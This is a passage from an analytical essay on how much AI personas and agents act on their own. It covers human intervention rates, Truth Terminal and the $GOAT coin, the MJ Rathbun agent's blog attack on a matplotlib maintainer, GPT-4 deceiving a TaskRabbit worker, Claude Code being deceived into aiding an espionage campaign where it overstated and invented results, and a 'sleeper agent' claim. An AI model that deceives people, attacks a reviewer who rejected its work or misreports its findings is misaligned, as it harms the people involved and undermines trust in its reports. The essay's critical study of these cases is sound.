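People resolved 76 per cent of these difficulties, nearly always by giving the agent missing information or correcting it. They edited the work or took it over in only 3.9 per cent of cases. Anthropic similarly found that people most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections. Measuring people's contribution by who wrote the final text would leave out almost all of this help.

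The 76 per cent covers only tasks with a recorded difficulty, so it is not the share of all tasks that need a person. It may be too high even for those tasks, because people are more likely to remember a problem they had to solve than one the agent fixed while they were doing something else. The participants were describing their own project, and Guo and colleagues do not explain how they sampled the tasks.

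The human share also depends on which decisions one counts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of planning decisions (what to do) but only 20 per cent of execution decisions (how to do it). At those rates, a user would make 45 per cent of all decisions in a session with ten of each kind, but only 25 per cent in a session with ten planning decisions and ninety execution decisions, even though the user's share of the planning was the same in both.

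A person and an AI can both contribute to a single decision. In the Atria Dawn project, people made the final choice in 85.5 per cent of decisions about methods and parameters, but in 55.4 per cent of these decisions, a person chose an option the AI had proposed. A log that recorded only who made the final choice would leave out the AI's proposals.

### Applying these rates to a persona

Intervention rates can look very different because they use different units. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports at least one intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents and that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure and a rate of 5 per cent of turns could describe the same habits. If a user interrupts each turn with an independent probability of 5 per cent, a task with fourteen turns has a 51 per cent chance of at least one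 interruption.

The same arithmetic applies to personas. If an operator intervened in 5 per cent of posts, there would be a 92 per cent chance of at least one intervention in fifty posts, but any particular post would probably have had none. One edited post in a persona's history is therefore weak evidence that a person shaped the others. An operator's statement that the agent "usually" runs alone is also weak evidence that it produced a particular viral post alone.

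Nobody knows whether the 5 per cent figure applies to personas. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, and software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. They can't test a joke or a complaint that way, and an operator who wants attention has a reason to favour the most dramatic drafts. These studies also don't report how often people pick one finished draft out of twenty, which is how Pilchard's operator had the most influence.

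Ordinary chat records are also a poor guide to how often people step in with agents. A chatbot writes only when somebody sends it a message, so people are bound to lead more often than they do with an agent that runs on a timer. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from the Claude.ai website, excluding Anthropic's agent products. A model classed 72 per cent of them as led by the human with the AI assisting, and 18.2 per cent as done by the AI with little or no human input.

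The closest match to a persona left running on its timer may be one small category in the API data, in which agents monitored systems during "heartbeat checks". This category averaged 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy, among the highest scores that Anthropic lists. The later study of planning and execution decisions excluded sessions without a person present. Anthropic says these sessions make up a substantial share of activity, so the published rates are least informative about agents that run unattended.

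Operators also differ a great deal in how much autonomy they give their agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers about this for eleven kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in the answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1 per cent, so who runs an agent is a better guide to its autonomy than the kind of work it does.

Even logs of the right agent are incomplete. They can show that an operator typed "post something about your day", which the timing of a post can't reveal, but they can't show whether the operator hoped the agent would complain about the off switch. They also omit anything done outside the software, such as an edit made in another program. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that looks autonomous in its API data may have a person checking the results later.

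Much of the evidence also comes from companies that sell the agents. The 97 per cent approval rate appeared in a post announcing that an automated check would replace manual approval, so the company had a reason to present manual approval as a formality. Independent data don't always match the companies' findings. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, it asked in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted. The difference could come from the users, the period or how each study defined a question.

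In a dispute over a single post, the operator's own log would be more useful than these averages, but it may not exist. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20 per cent of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

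## Two cases compared: Truth Terminal and MJ Rathbun

Usage records give averages over many agents, but arguments about AI personas usually concern one account and often a single post. Enough material exists on both Truth Terminal and MJ Rathbun for outsiders to ask who wrote the character, who chose each output, what records exist and who had reasons to distort the story. Truth Terminal's operator openly filtered its posts. MJ Rathbun became famous for a post that its operator denies having read before it went online.

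### A coin and an attack

In March 2024, Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, launched Infinite Backrooms, a website on which two copies of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus talked to each other endlessly. In one conversation they invented a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web. Ayrey then fine-tuned another model and connected it to an account on X. *Truth Terminal*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reconstructs the events, dates the account's first posts to 17 June 2024.

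The account had only a few dozen followers when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen discovered it, according to Helm, who profiled Ayrey for The Information. In July, Andreessen and the bot negotiated in public. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that the bot asked for a processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

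On 10 October, Truth Terminal posted about an imaginary species, Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, an X user pointed it to a new cryptocurrency of that name, $GOAT, which somebody else had created. Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any, and twelve minutes later the account endorsed it. Blake Dodge reports in Pirate Wires that the coin's total market value then rose to $1.3 billion.

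The second case began in February 2026, when a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun, using the persona MJ Rathbun, submitted a small code change to improve the performance of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that the change was clearly AI-generated and that the account's profile carried the crustacean emoji typical of OpenClaw agents. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human in the loop for new code and that the maintainers had set this task aside to teach beginners.

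The agent replied with a link to its own blog, where a post of about 1,100 words accused Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. According to a passage of the post reproduced in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". An apology followed on the same blog. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and described the project as a "social experiment".

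### Who wrote the characters

Truth Terminal's character came mostly from its fine-tuning data. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he wanted a copy of himself to talk to Claude, so he trained a model on his own side of their conversations. An error in his code gave far too much weight to the messages that had made Claude refuse. He had hoped for his curious and reflective side, but the model came out like a crude, attention-seeking teenager. On this account, the model supplied none of the data for its character, and Ayrey determined that character without intending to.

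Other accounts of the training differ. The introduction to Agnew's interview, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, describes 500 megabytes of data and conversations with a modified Claude Opus. The LessWrong reconstruction describes about 500 of the strangest Infinite Backrooms conversations, plus a paper on AI-generated religions that Ayrey had drafted with Claude's help. If that is right, Claude wrote most of the material and Ayrey mainly selected it. The two versions could both be partly true, but they differ considerably on whose voice the model learned.

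The accounts also disagree about which model Ayrey started from. Agnew says it was Llama 70b, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, while the reconstruction gives Llama 3.1-70b. Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, five weeks after the account's first posts, so that version can't have written those posts or negotiated with Andreessen. Either the version in the reconstruction is wrong or Ayrey later moved the persona to a newer model. To find out what fine-tuning added, a researcher would need to know which original model to use for comparison.

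The reconstruction is probably also wrong that Ayrey fine-tuned Claude Opus itself on material from the message board 4chan. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, and Pirate Wires attributes the strange Infinite Backrooms conversations to Ayrey's prompts.

MJ Rathbun's character is easier to inspect because it was written in a persona file, which the operator shared. The opening of the OpenClaw template had become "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Other lines told the agent to have strong opinions, to support free speech, not to stand down when it was right, and not to let "humans or AI" intimidate it. But the file also contained the rule "Don't be an asshole", which an agent could reasonably have taken as a reason to leave Shambaugh alone.

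It is unclear who wrote those lines. Shambaugh thinks the misspellings point to a person, while other lines read like AI writing. The template invites the model to update the file, and the operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared or changed. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, where it could have picked up ideas. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history, but the operator supplied only one version. The agent published a copy that matched it except for the last several lines, which were missing. The match is good evidence of what the file contained when the copies were made, but not when the agent wrote the attack.

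The operator said they switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Unless the operator can say which model was running at the time, nobody can attribute the attack to a particular one. The same persona file might produce an attack with one model and a polite reply with another.

### Who chose each output

Ayrey acknowledged early on that he filtered Truth Terminal's posts. In July 2024, three months before $GOAT existed, he said that the bot's "tweets are its own" but that he checked them first for "isms and infohazards", according to International Business Times. "Isms" presumably covers racism and sexism, and "infohazards" covers information that could do harm. In March 2025, he mentioned to Pirate Wires "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet".

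If approval filters out only a few offensive posts, the feed gives a fair picture of what the model writes about most subjects. But Ayrey described something more active to Agnew: "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions". He added that he worked his way towards novelty. This resembles the branch-by-branch selection behind janus's "Language Ex Machina", a method that can steer a conversation towards almost anything the model is able to write.

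Under either description, the tweets can be called the bot's "own" if that means only that the model produced the words. But the two descriptions have very different implications for what the feed shows about the model. Ayrey doesn't say how often he worked in each way. He may have used the filter for routine replies and the branches for longer pieces.

He also edited the model's output at least once. When Truth Terminal gave Andreessen a bitcoin address, it put the word "reflections" at the end, and Ayrey removed it. Moneycessity's *This AI Just Changed Investing Forever* quotes a comment in which he admitted this at the time. The edit was trivial, but it made the address usable for a $50,000 payment.

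The model's surroundings also influenced its behaviour. *Truth Terminal* quotes part of a session in which the model used a simulated computer terminal to post on X. The terminal displayed a reminder, in capitals, to return to Twitter, and described the posting command as the model's best friend. Hoang (2024), in *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’*, reports Ayrey's explanation that the posts came from an exchange between two AI models, with reinforcement from the audience. Either Ayrey or the second model could have written the reminder.

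The audience sometimes pressured the bot directly as well as reinforcing its behaviour. According to Pirate Wires, the bot once promoted a token because somebody had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey later added a filter that reduced its dealings with the crypto world. The share of posts about coins therefore depended on the model, on strangers who wanted it to mention their coins, and on how much of this Ayrey would tolerate.

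MJ Rathbun's operator describes almost no involvement of this sort. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length, they say they told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own reminders and blog often about its work. After that, they mostly sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its code changes, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

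Under an information measure, that answer contributes almost nothing to the text of any reply, but it matters because it told the agent to stop bringing replies to a person who might have refused one. The instruction to blog also mattered. The operator had asked for a running public account of the agent's dealings on GitHub, so a post about a rejection was close to what they had requested, although an attack on the reviewer was not.

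In the statement, the operator denies instructing the attack or reviewing the post, but between those denials writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Read literally, this is an admission of directing the attack. It contradicts the rest of the paragraph, so the operator almost certainly left out a "not", and Shambaugh treats the passage as a denial. The wording still matters because the statement is the main testimony about who directed the attack, and the operator's anonymity makes it hard for anyone to follow up.

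### When every draft agrees

Someone who doubts that Truth Terminal really "wanted" to endorse $GOAT could point out that Ayrey might have kept generating replies until one endorsed it. Ayrey could answer by showing all the drafts. If he had generated ten replies to his question and all of them had endorsed the coin, that would be much stronger evidence about the model than if one had endorsed it and nine had ridiculed it, even though the published post would be the same.

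If the model endorses the coin with probability p each time, and the drafts are independent, the chance that all n drafts endorse it is

pⁿ.

If p is one half, the chance of ten endorsements in a row is about one in a thousand. An operator who selects from n drafts needs only one endorsement. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as with Pilchard's off switch.

We can solve these formulas for the lowest plausible rate, counting a rate as plausible if it would produce the result at least one time in twenty.

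| Drafts generated | Lowest plausible rate if every draft endorses | Lowest plausible rate if at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 55% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 74% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 86% | 0.3% |

Ten drafts that all endorse the coin would therefore show that the model endorses it most of the time when asked in this way, and more drafts that agree would strengthen that evidence. But if the operator could choose among ten drafts and published only one, its endorsement could have come from a model that endorses the coin once in two hundred tries. This evidence gets weaker as the number of drafts to choose from grows.

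Agreement among the drafts also means that the operator's choice between them couldn't have changed the answer. Ayrey's choice would have affected the wording and the jokes, but the account would have endorsed $GOAT whichever draft he picked. He could have stopped the endorsement by publishing nothing, so his approval would still be one of its causes.

Even if all ten drafts endorsed $GOAT, the wording of the question might explain why. Ayrey asked the bot whether it would buy a specific coin named after an idea it had just posted, and language models often go along with a suggestion, particularly one that suits their character. The ten drafts would measure how often the model endorses $GOAT when its operator brings it up, not how often it would do so unprompted. The first rate could be close to 100% even if the second were zero. A useful control would be to ask the same question about a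 coin unrelated to goatse, since a model that endorsed that coin in all ten drafts would simply be agreeable.

Training is another common cause that agreement among the drafts can't reveal. All ten would come from a model whose fine-tuning data, according to the reconstruction, included a paper about the goatse religion. A model trained on that paper will probably be enthusiastic about a coin named after the religion each time it is asked. The enthusiasm would be the fine-tuned model's own propensity, but it would also result from what Ayrey chose to train it on.

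The calculation also depends on the drafts being independent. If Ayrey had already steered the conversation through several branches towards enthusiasm for the coin, every draft would start from that point. If later drafts can draw on earlier ones, or if the temperature is close to zero, ten drafts may amount to little more than one draft repeated ten times. Unless an account runs on sealed hardware that its operator can't access, readers generally have only the operator's word for how many drafts there were.

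### A market lesson from a curated account

The LessWrong reconstruction leaves out nearly all of this. *Truth Terminal* says Ayrey's set-up let the model post autonomously, and concludes that the episode shows AI can manipulate markets. It then describes a hypothetical similar system that pushes prices to suit a large investment firm's trading strategy.

Months before the endorsement, Ayrey had said publicly that he filtered the posts. By 20 October 2024, a contributor to X's user-written fact-checks had described them as the bot's own content, "curated and posted by its human creator" (Birdwatch Archive, 2024). Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* likewise calls the label "AI agent memecoin" only half true, because Ayrey approved the tweets.

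The reconstruction's own timeline counts against its conclusion as well. In it, somebody else made the coin, a crypto enthusiast brought it to the bot, and Ayrey asked the question. The bot had mentioned plans for its own token, $TRUTH, but it didn't launch $GOAT. At each step from a joke about an imaginary species to a billion-dollar market, a person did something the model couldn't do.

Part of the lesson still holds, because posts under the name Truth Terminal did move prices. The reconstruction gives a second example from 21 October, when a brief endorsement of a coin called $Russell preceded a rise of 30 per cent within hours. It's reasonable to conclude that traders will act on posts from an account they believe to be an AI. They would do so whether Ayrey approved every post, picked the most exciting of twenty drafts or wrote them all himself, so the price movements can't be evidence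 about what the model does unsupervised.

The reconstruction's other claim is that Truth Terminal behaved like a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until something triggers it. The account didn't mention goatse between its launch and early July. On 5 July it announced that it was switching its main source of information to a 4chan board. Three days later it brought up goatse in a reply to a user who had written of "deep shitposts", and it kept returning to the subject.

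Either a trigger or a low base rate could explain this. Suppose that 3 per cent of the model's drafts mentioned goatse and that it published fifty posts before July. The chance that none of those posts mentioned it would be 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. If Ayrey had also rejected half of the goatse drafts as too crude, the chance would be about 46 per cent. Once the model had read back one mention, more would naturally follow. One would need the rejected drafts from June to show that the behaviour had been dormant.

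### Shambaugh's odds

Nobody has made a comparable admission of curating MJ Rathbun's output, so outsiders have had to infer the human role from indirect evidence. In the fullest attempt, Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent probability that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction, review or approval, a 20 per cent probability that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent probability that a person was pretending to be an AI agent.

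The 75 per cent covers two possibilities that Shambaugh doesn't weigh separately. The operator may have written a combative persona file and then left the agent unsupervised, or the agent may have made the file more combative through its own edits. He thinks the truth is probably in between, and that the operator supplied several lines, the agent changed or added others, and the operator then supervised the agent only loosely.

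Shambaugh's best physical evidence is a log of the account's GitHub activity, which he assembled using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The log shows the agent working for 59 hours without a long break, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. When he first published the log, he took it as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

The log is good evidence against a lone person at a keyboard, who would have had to sleep. It doesn't show whether the operator ordered the attack, because an agent can run for 59 hours and receive a single instruction in the eighth. Suppose the three explanations start out equally probable, and the log is equally likely whether the agent acted on its own or on the operator's orders, but a tenth as likely if a person was posing as an AI. The probabilities become 48, 48 and 5 per cent. On these assumptions,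 the log alone lowers the impostor theory to Shambaugh's figure and leaves the other two equally probable.

Many of the other items have the same weakness, as the table shows.

| Evidence | Agent acted alone | Operator directed or approved it | Person posing as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of steady activity | Expected | Expected | Unlikely without shifts or a script |
| Existing blog and GitHub history | Expected | Expected | Possible, but laborious |
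| Long posts, produced fast, in an AI's style | Expected | Expected | Expected if the person used a chatbot |
| Persona file that suits the attack | Expected | Possible | Possible, if the person invented it |
| Operator's denial | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| An apology and no further attacks | Plausible | Plausible if the operator took fright | Plausible |
| Anonymous confession after six days | Plausible | Plausible | Less likely |

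The writing style is good evidence that a model wrote the attack and a person wrote the operator's statement. The attack has the dashes, headings and short lead-in questions typical of AI text, while the statement rambles and contains spelling mistakes. The statement also has curly apostrophes, which suggests that someone wrote it in a word processor, while the agent's posts have straight ones. But Shambaugh's third explanation includes a person who prompted a chatbot by hand, and that person's posts would have the same style and appear just as fast.

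In the Truth Terminal case too, Hoang reports that a typo in one of the account's posts led people to suspect a human author. Ayrey replied that his model spelled worse the longer it read Twitter, because it imitated what it had read. That is plausible for a model fine-tuned to sound like a teenager on a forum, so a typo in its posts is weak evidence of a human author. The models behind most coding agents rarely confuse "your" and "you're", so the slip in MJ Rathbun's persona file is better evidence of one.

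Moving from even odds to Shambaugh's 75 against 20 requires evidence that is almost four times as likely if the agent acted alone as if the operator was involved. Two clues that each favoured autonomy by two to one would be enough, so his figures don't require conclusive evidence. But the available clues are weaker than they look.

Shambaugh treats as evidence the agent's comment that its operator gave corrective guidance only after the incident. In the same exchange the agent claimed to have deployed itself, and when Shambaugh first reported the comment, he called it confused and advised against relying on it. He also suggests that nobody was watching, since the attack stayed online after the apology. But the operator wrote in their statement that the agent told them about the hostile reactions and that they replied "you should act more professional", so somebody was reading at least some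 of the agent's messages and left the post up.

The match between the two copies of the persona file adds little evidence, because the operator had access to both the machine and the blog. Shambaugh lists the operator's decision to come forward under both explanations. He counts it as a sign of good faith under the first and of bad faith under the second, because the operator took six days to come forward and did so anonymously.

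Lack of motive is a better argument. Before the attack, nobody had much reason to expect that a quarrel over a minor code change would become international news. Somebody did create a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN, but only an hour or two after the story became popular on the forum Hacker News, and Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders were probably responsible. The apology also fits poorly with an operator trolling for attention.

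Usage records also provide a starting estimate. If people interrupt coding agents in roughly 5 to 9 per cent of turns, an operator probably had no hand in any given action. That favours Shambaugh's first explanation, but less strongly than the raw figures alone would, because the post was the most extreme thing the agent is known to have done, and an operator is more likely to have been involved in an extreme post than in a routine bug fix.

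On the other side, much of the case for a directed attack consists of reasons it can't be ruled out. The operator is anonymous, could have invented the persona file and was able to message the agent throughout the 59 hours. Outsiders have no logs beyond what is on GitHub. In a comment on Schneier's post *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. He is right that proof would require the prompt, but its absence isn't evidence of whether it contained an order to attack.

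One of Shambaugh's readers found the attack too different in tone from the rest of the agent's blog, and suspected an operator who identified with the character and took the rejection personally. Unlike most of the items above, her argument could separate the first two explanations, and anyone could test it by comparing the attack with the agent's other posts.

The impostor theory has even less evidence behind it. Shambaugh cites the novelty of the attack and an estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as bots produced 54 per cent of Moltbook's activity. That estimate is Li's figure for the share of scored agents with irregular timing, and Shambaugh notes that it might only reflect people prompting their agents. Without the estimate, there is little reason to prefer this theory beyond a general suspicion of hoaxes.

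Shambaugh's second category, "semi-autonomous", also combines two histories, one in which the operator told the agent to attack and one in which the agent proposed the attack and the operator allowed it. In the second, the model would still have come up with the attack by itself. If half of the category's 20 per cent belongs there, the chance that the idea was the model's rises to 85 per cent. All the posts that Ayrey read and approved would also count as "semi-autonomous", although nobody thinks he dictated them.

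Even if we knew the agent had acted alone, we wouldn't know how often agents do this. People heard about MJ Rathbun because it attacked someone, and agents that accept a rejection quietly don't make the news. Suppose that agents retaliate after one rejection in 5,000 and that maintainers have rejected 10,000 of their proposals. The chance of at least one attack is then about 86 per cent. The public sees the most alarming result out of thousands, just as it would if an operator published only the most alarming draft.

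A researcher could estimate how often models attack without an operator by giving several of them the published persona file and Shambaugh's rejection, then running each many times. If attacks were common, there would be less need to suppose that a person ordered this one. The results would be approximate, because the agent's memory files and the identity of the model are missing, and newer models may have been trained on accounts of the incident.

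### Who gained from which account

Ayrey had a financial interest in people believing that Truth Terminal was autonomous. Hoang reports that $GOAT fell from $0.40 to $0.20 in a day after the typo because traders suspected that a human ran the account, and that it recovered to $0.33 once Ayrey had explained. Ayrey said that he held 1.25 million of the coins, so on paper he lost $250,000 in the fall and regained about $160,000 in the recovery. New coins swing in price for many reasons, so suspicion may not account for the whole fall.

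Ayrey also had artistic reasons. Pirate Wires describes him as committed to treating the bot as a sovereign entity, and reports that he had set up a foundation so that the bot could enter contracts through human custodians. In the same article, Dodge writes that Truth Terminal had reached a certain level of success "all on its own", but also mentions the posts Ayrey had held back.

This makes Ayrey's admissions more believable than his assurances. He said publicly that he filtered the posts before $GOAT existed, and he told Agnew that he selected branches after the coin had given him a reason not to admit human involvement. Both his project and his coins depended on people believing his claim that the bot's personality is "extremely real".

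MJ Rathbun's operator held no known coins but had a reason to avoid blame. If the agent acted alone, the operator was careless, but if the operator gave the order, they arranged a personal attack on a volunteer. Their denial is therefore weak evidence. Their admission that they kept telling the agent not to ask them is fairly strong evidence, because it makes them look worse. Ayrey stood to gain if the model got more of the credit, and this operator stood to gain if it got more of the blame, so both had a reason to encourage people to attribute too much to the model.

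The people who spread the stories had similar reasons. A widely shared post quoted by the Daily Dot said that Andreessen had sent an AI agent money "to help it escape into the wild" and that it had since "spawned" a crypto worth $150 million. Shambaugh was unusually open about his uncertainty, and argued that whether the agent had acted on its own mattered little to the people such attacks could hurt. Yet in the summary at the top of his posts he states flatly that it acted "autonomously", and Schneier reproduced that summary without saying how likely this was.

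Sceptics can also overstate their case. Ayrey credited Truth Terminal with creating a website for $GOAT and helping to register its address. Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* says the bot "didn't do any of this", and points out that a person had to enable the registration and later fix a technical fault at the registrar. This is good evidence that the bot couldn't have launched the site alone, but it doesn't show that the model contributed nothing. A person who completes a registration may be carrying out the model's proposal or their own, and the registrar's records would look the same either way.

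## When developers and evaluators report how autonomous a system was

Ayrey and the operator of MJ Rathbun described their own projects, and outsiders had few records to check their accounts against. AI companies and professional evaluators usually have better logs, but they also take part in the events they report. An evaluator writes the prompts and may help the model when it gets stuck, and a developer may choose which outputs to publish. In three widely reported cases, the people involved disclosed much of what they had done, but their headline claims and other people's retellings often left it out.

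### The worker who asked GPT-4 if it was a robot

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document about the model's risks and safety tests. The card included a short excerpt from a test by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. Boing Boing (2023) reprinted the excerpt as a list of steps. In the test, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to get help solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Vice wrote that GPT-4 had "tricked, or actively deceived, a real human", but also noted that some details of the experiment were unclear.

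The evaluators later published an annotated transcript that shows who supplied each part of the run. Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* explains that researchers were allowed at the time to help the model past obstacles that seemed trivial, because they wanted to explore capabilities just beyond what the model could do.

| Part of the run | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Task of hiring a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service | Evaluators' prompt |
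| TaskRabbit account, false name and debit card with $250 | Evaluators' prompt |
| Job description, $20 fee and choice of worker | Model |
| Typing, clicking and taking screenshots | Researcher, following the model's commands |
| Decision to test the new account by logging in | Model |
| Idea of asking the worker to solve the login CAPTCHA | Researcher, replacing the model's own plan |
| Message asking the worker to do so | Model |
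| Decision to deny being a robot, and the excuse | Model |
| End of the run, after the CAPTCHA timed out | Researcher |

The researcher's most important intervention came when the model reached a CAPTCHA on the login page. The model planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher deleted this plan and wrote, in the model's place, that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. Without that hint, the model might never have gone back to the worker, who would then have had no reason to ask whether it was a robot.

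The researcher therefore helped create the situation in which the model lied, but did not write the lie. None of the published prompts instructs the model to hide that it is an AI. In those prompts, the evaluators did name it Mary Brown and tell it that it couldn't process images, so its excuse presented that limitation as a human one.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object that people who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. The transcript supports both points. They also write that nobody can tell whether the researcher encouraged the model to lie, because the prompts and transcript are not public. This is mostly wrong. The transcript shows the hint about the worker but none about lying, although some doubt remains because the evaluators withheld the opening prompt and some exact wording.

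The blogger thinkingaides points out in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* that the original task was only to get someone to open the account. The worker reported having done this before the model told any lie. In another post, *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, the same blogger says the lie arose only when staff directed GPT-4 to log in. But according to the transcript, the model wrote that it should check the account and opened the login page before anyone stepped in. The blogger was correcting a story that attributed too much to the model, but wrongly blamed the staff for the move to log in.

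The run shows that GPT-4 could produce a deceptive answer without an explicit instruction to deceive. The evaluators could have estimated how often it would do so by replaying the conversation up to the worker's question a hundred times, without a real worker. Because the model never got into the account, the run doesn't show that GPT-4 could get past a CAPTCHA, even with help.

### Eighty to ninety per cent of an espionage campaign

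Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking operation that targeted roughly thirty organisations and succeeded against a handful. The company attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code. The attackers chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude, and told Claude that it was doing defensive work for a legitimate security firm. They also approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Claude did most of the work between those decisions.

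In the full report, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of "all tactical work" and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". In a web summary with the same title, it credits the AI with 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign and says people had "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. Tactical work, total effort and the campaign are different quantities. For example, choosing targets and building the attack software are part of the campaign but are hardly tactical work.

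Other accounts again changed what the percentage measured, or made the human role sound smaller. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) applies the percentage to the "intrusion lifecycle". The Decoder reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the attacks ran with essentially the click of a button and minimal human interaction afterwards. The same article also mentions that people were needed at a few critical points.

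Anthropic inferred the share from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but gave no formula. Simple counts produce quite different figures. In the report's example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In its example of extracting a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times in each example are paired, and likewise the longest, Claude's share of the working time is 95 to 97 per cent.

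Claude made thousands of requests and people made only a few decisions, so its share would be above 99 per cent if we counted requests. It would be zero if we counted approvals at the main decision points, because people gave all of them. The published figure is probably an overall judgement that perhaps allows somewhat for preparation the examples leave out.

The report treats the pace as proof that Claude was working autonomously. Nobody can type several requests a second for long, so software must have been sending them. But like the timing of posts on Moltbook, the pace is evidence of what triggered each action and doesn't show who decided its purpose. The web summary originally put the peak at thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The corrected rate is still too fast for a person, so the argument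 holds, but the first version exaggerated the evidence.

Anthropic could also see only what the attackers did with Claude. Its logs would not include time that people spent planning, writing software elsewhere or checking results, so its estimate of human effort may well be too low. The checking may have taken a while, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, and Anthropic acknowledges that the attackers had to validate Claude's claims carefully. The logs would also leave out any work that the attackers gave to other AI systems, which would instead make the estimate of AI's total share of the work too low.

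PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that cybersecurity critics were sceptical. Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Claims "90% Autonomous" AI Hacking Campaign* summarises one of their objections, that Anthropic's account implies malicious hackers get far better results from AI than anyone else does. This is a better reason to doubt how well the attack worked than how much of it Claude carried out, because an AI can do 90 per cent of the work and do it badly, and most of the targets seem to have escaped.

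The company's interests don't resolve the question either. A high figure makes Claude look capable and supports the report's advice that security teams should adopt AI for defence, but it also draws attention to a serious misuse of the company's own product.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Suppose Pilchard's operator asks it for an article about the local harbour, and the job takes 100 steps. In 95 of them, the model searches, takes notes, writes and formats without anyone watching. At the other five, it stops to ask the operator a question:

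- Should the article be about the ferry or the fish market?
- Should it support the council's plan or oppose it?
- Should it be serious or comic?
- Should it name the official in charge?
- Should it go to the forum or the local newspaper?

The five answers allow 2⁵, or 32, outcomes. Suppose also that the same answers always lead to the same article, apart from small differences in phrasing. If each automatic step takes one minute and each decision takes the operator five minutes, the model's share depends on the unit as follows.

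| Unit | Model's share |
|---|---|
| Steps | 95% |
| Logged actions, if the software records each automatic step as ten actions | 99.5% |
| Working time | 79% |
| Choices that determine the outcome | 0% |

All four figures are correct. The share of working time is useful for estimating how much labour the operator saved. The official named in the article would care more about the last row, because the operator decided to name them. The second row is a reason to be wary of shares based on raw logs, since more detailed logging raises the model's share without changing who did what.

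The number of human decisions can be just as misleading, because people may approve the model's proposals without reading them. In the espionage case, the operators reviewed Claude's recommendations before approving them, but Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused. Four to six decision points per campaign could mean close control if the operators rejected half of Claude's proposals, or very little if they accepted everything. The refusal rate would help readers more than the number of decision points.

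### One accepted paper out of how many?

In 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that a paper written entirely by AI had passed peer review. Its system, The AI Scientist-v2, proposes research ideas, writes and runs the code for experiments, and writes up the results. With the organisers' consent, the company submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. They gave one of the three an average score of 6.33 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold.

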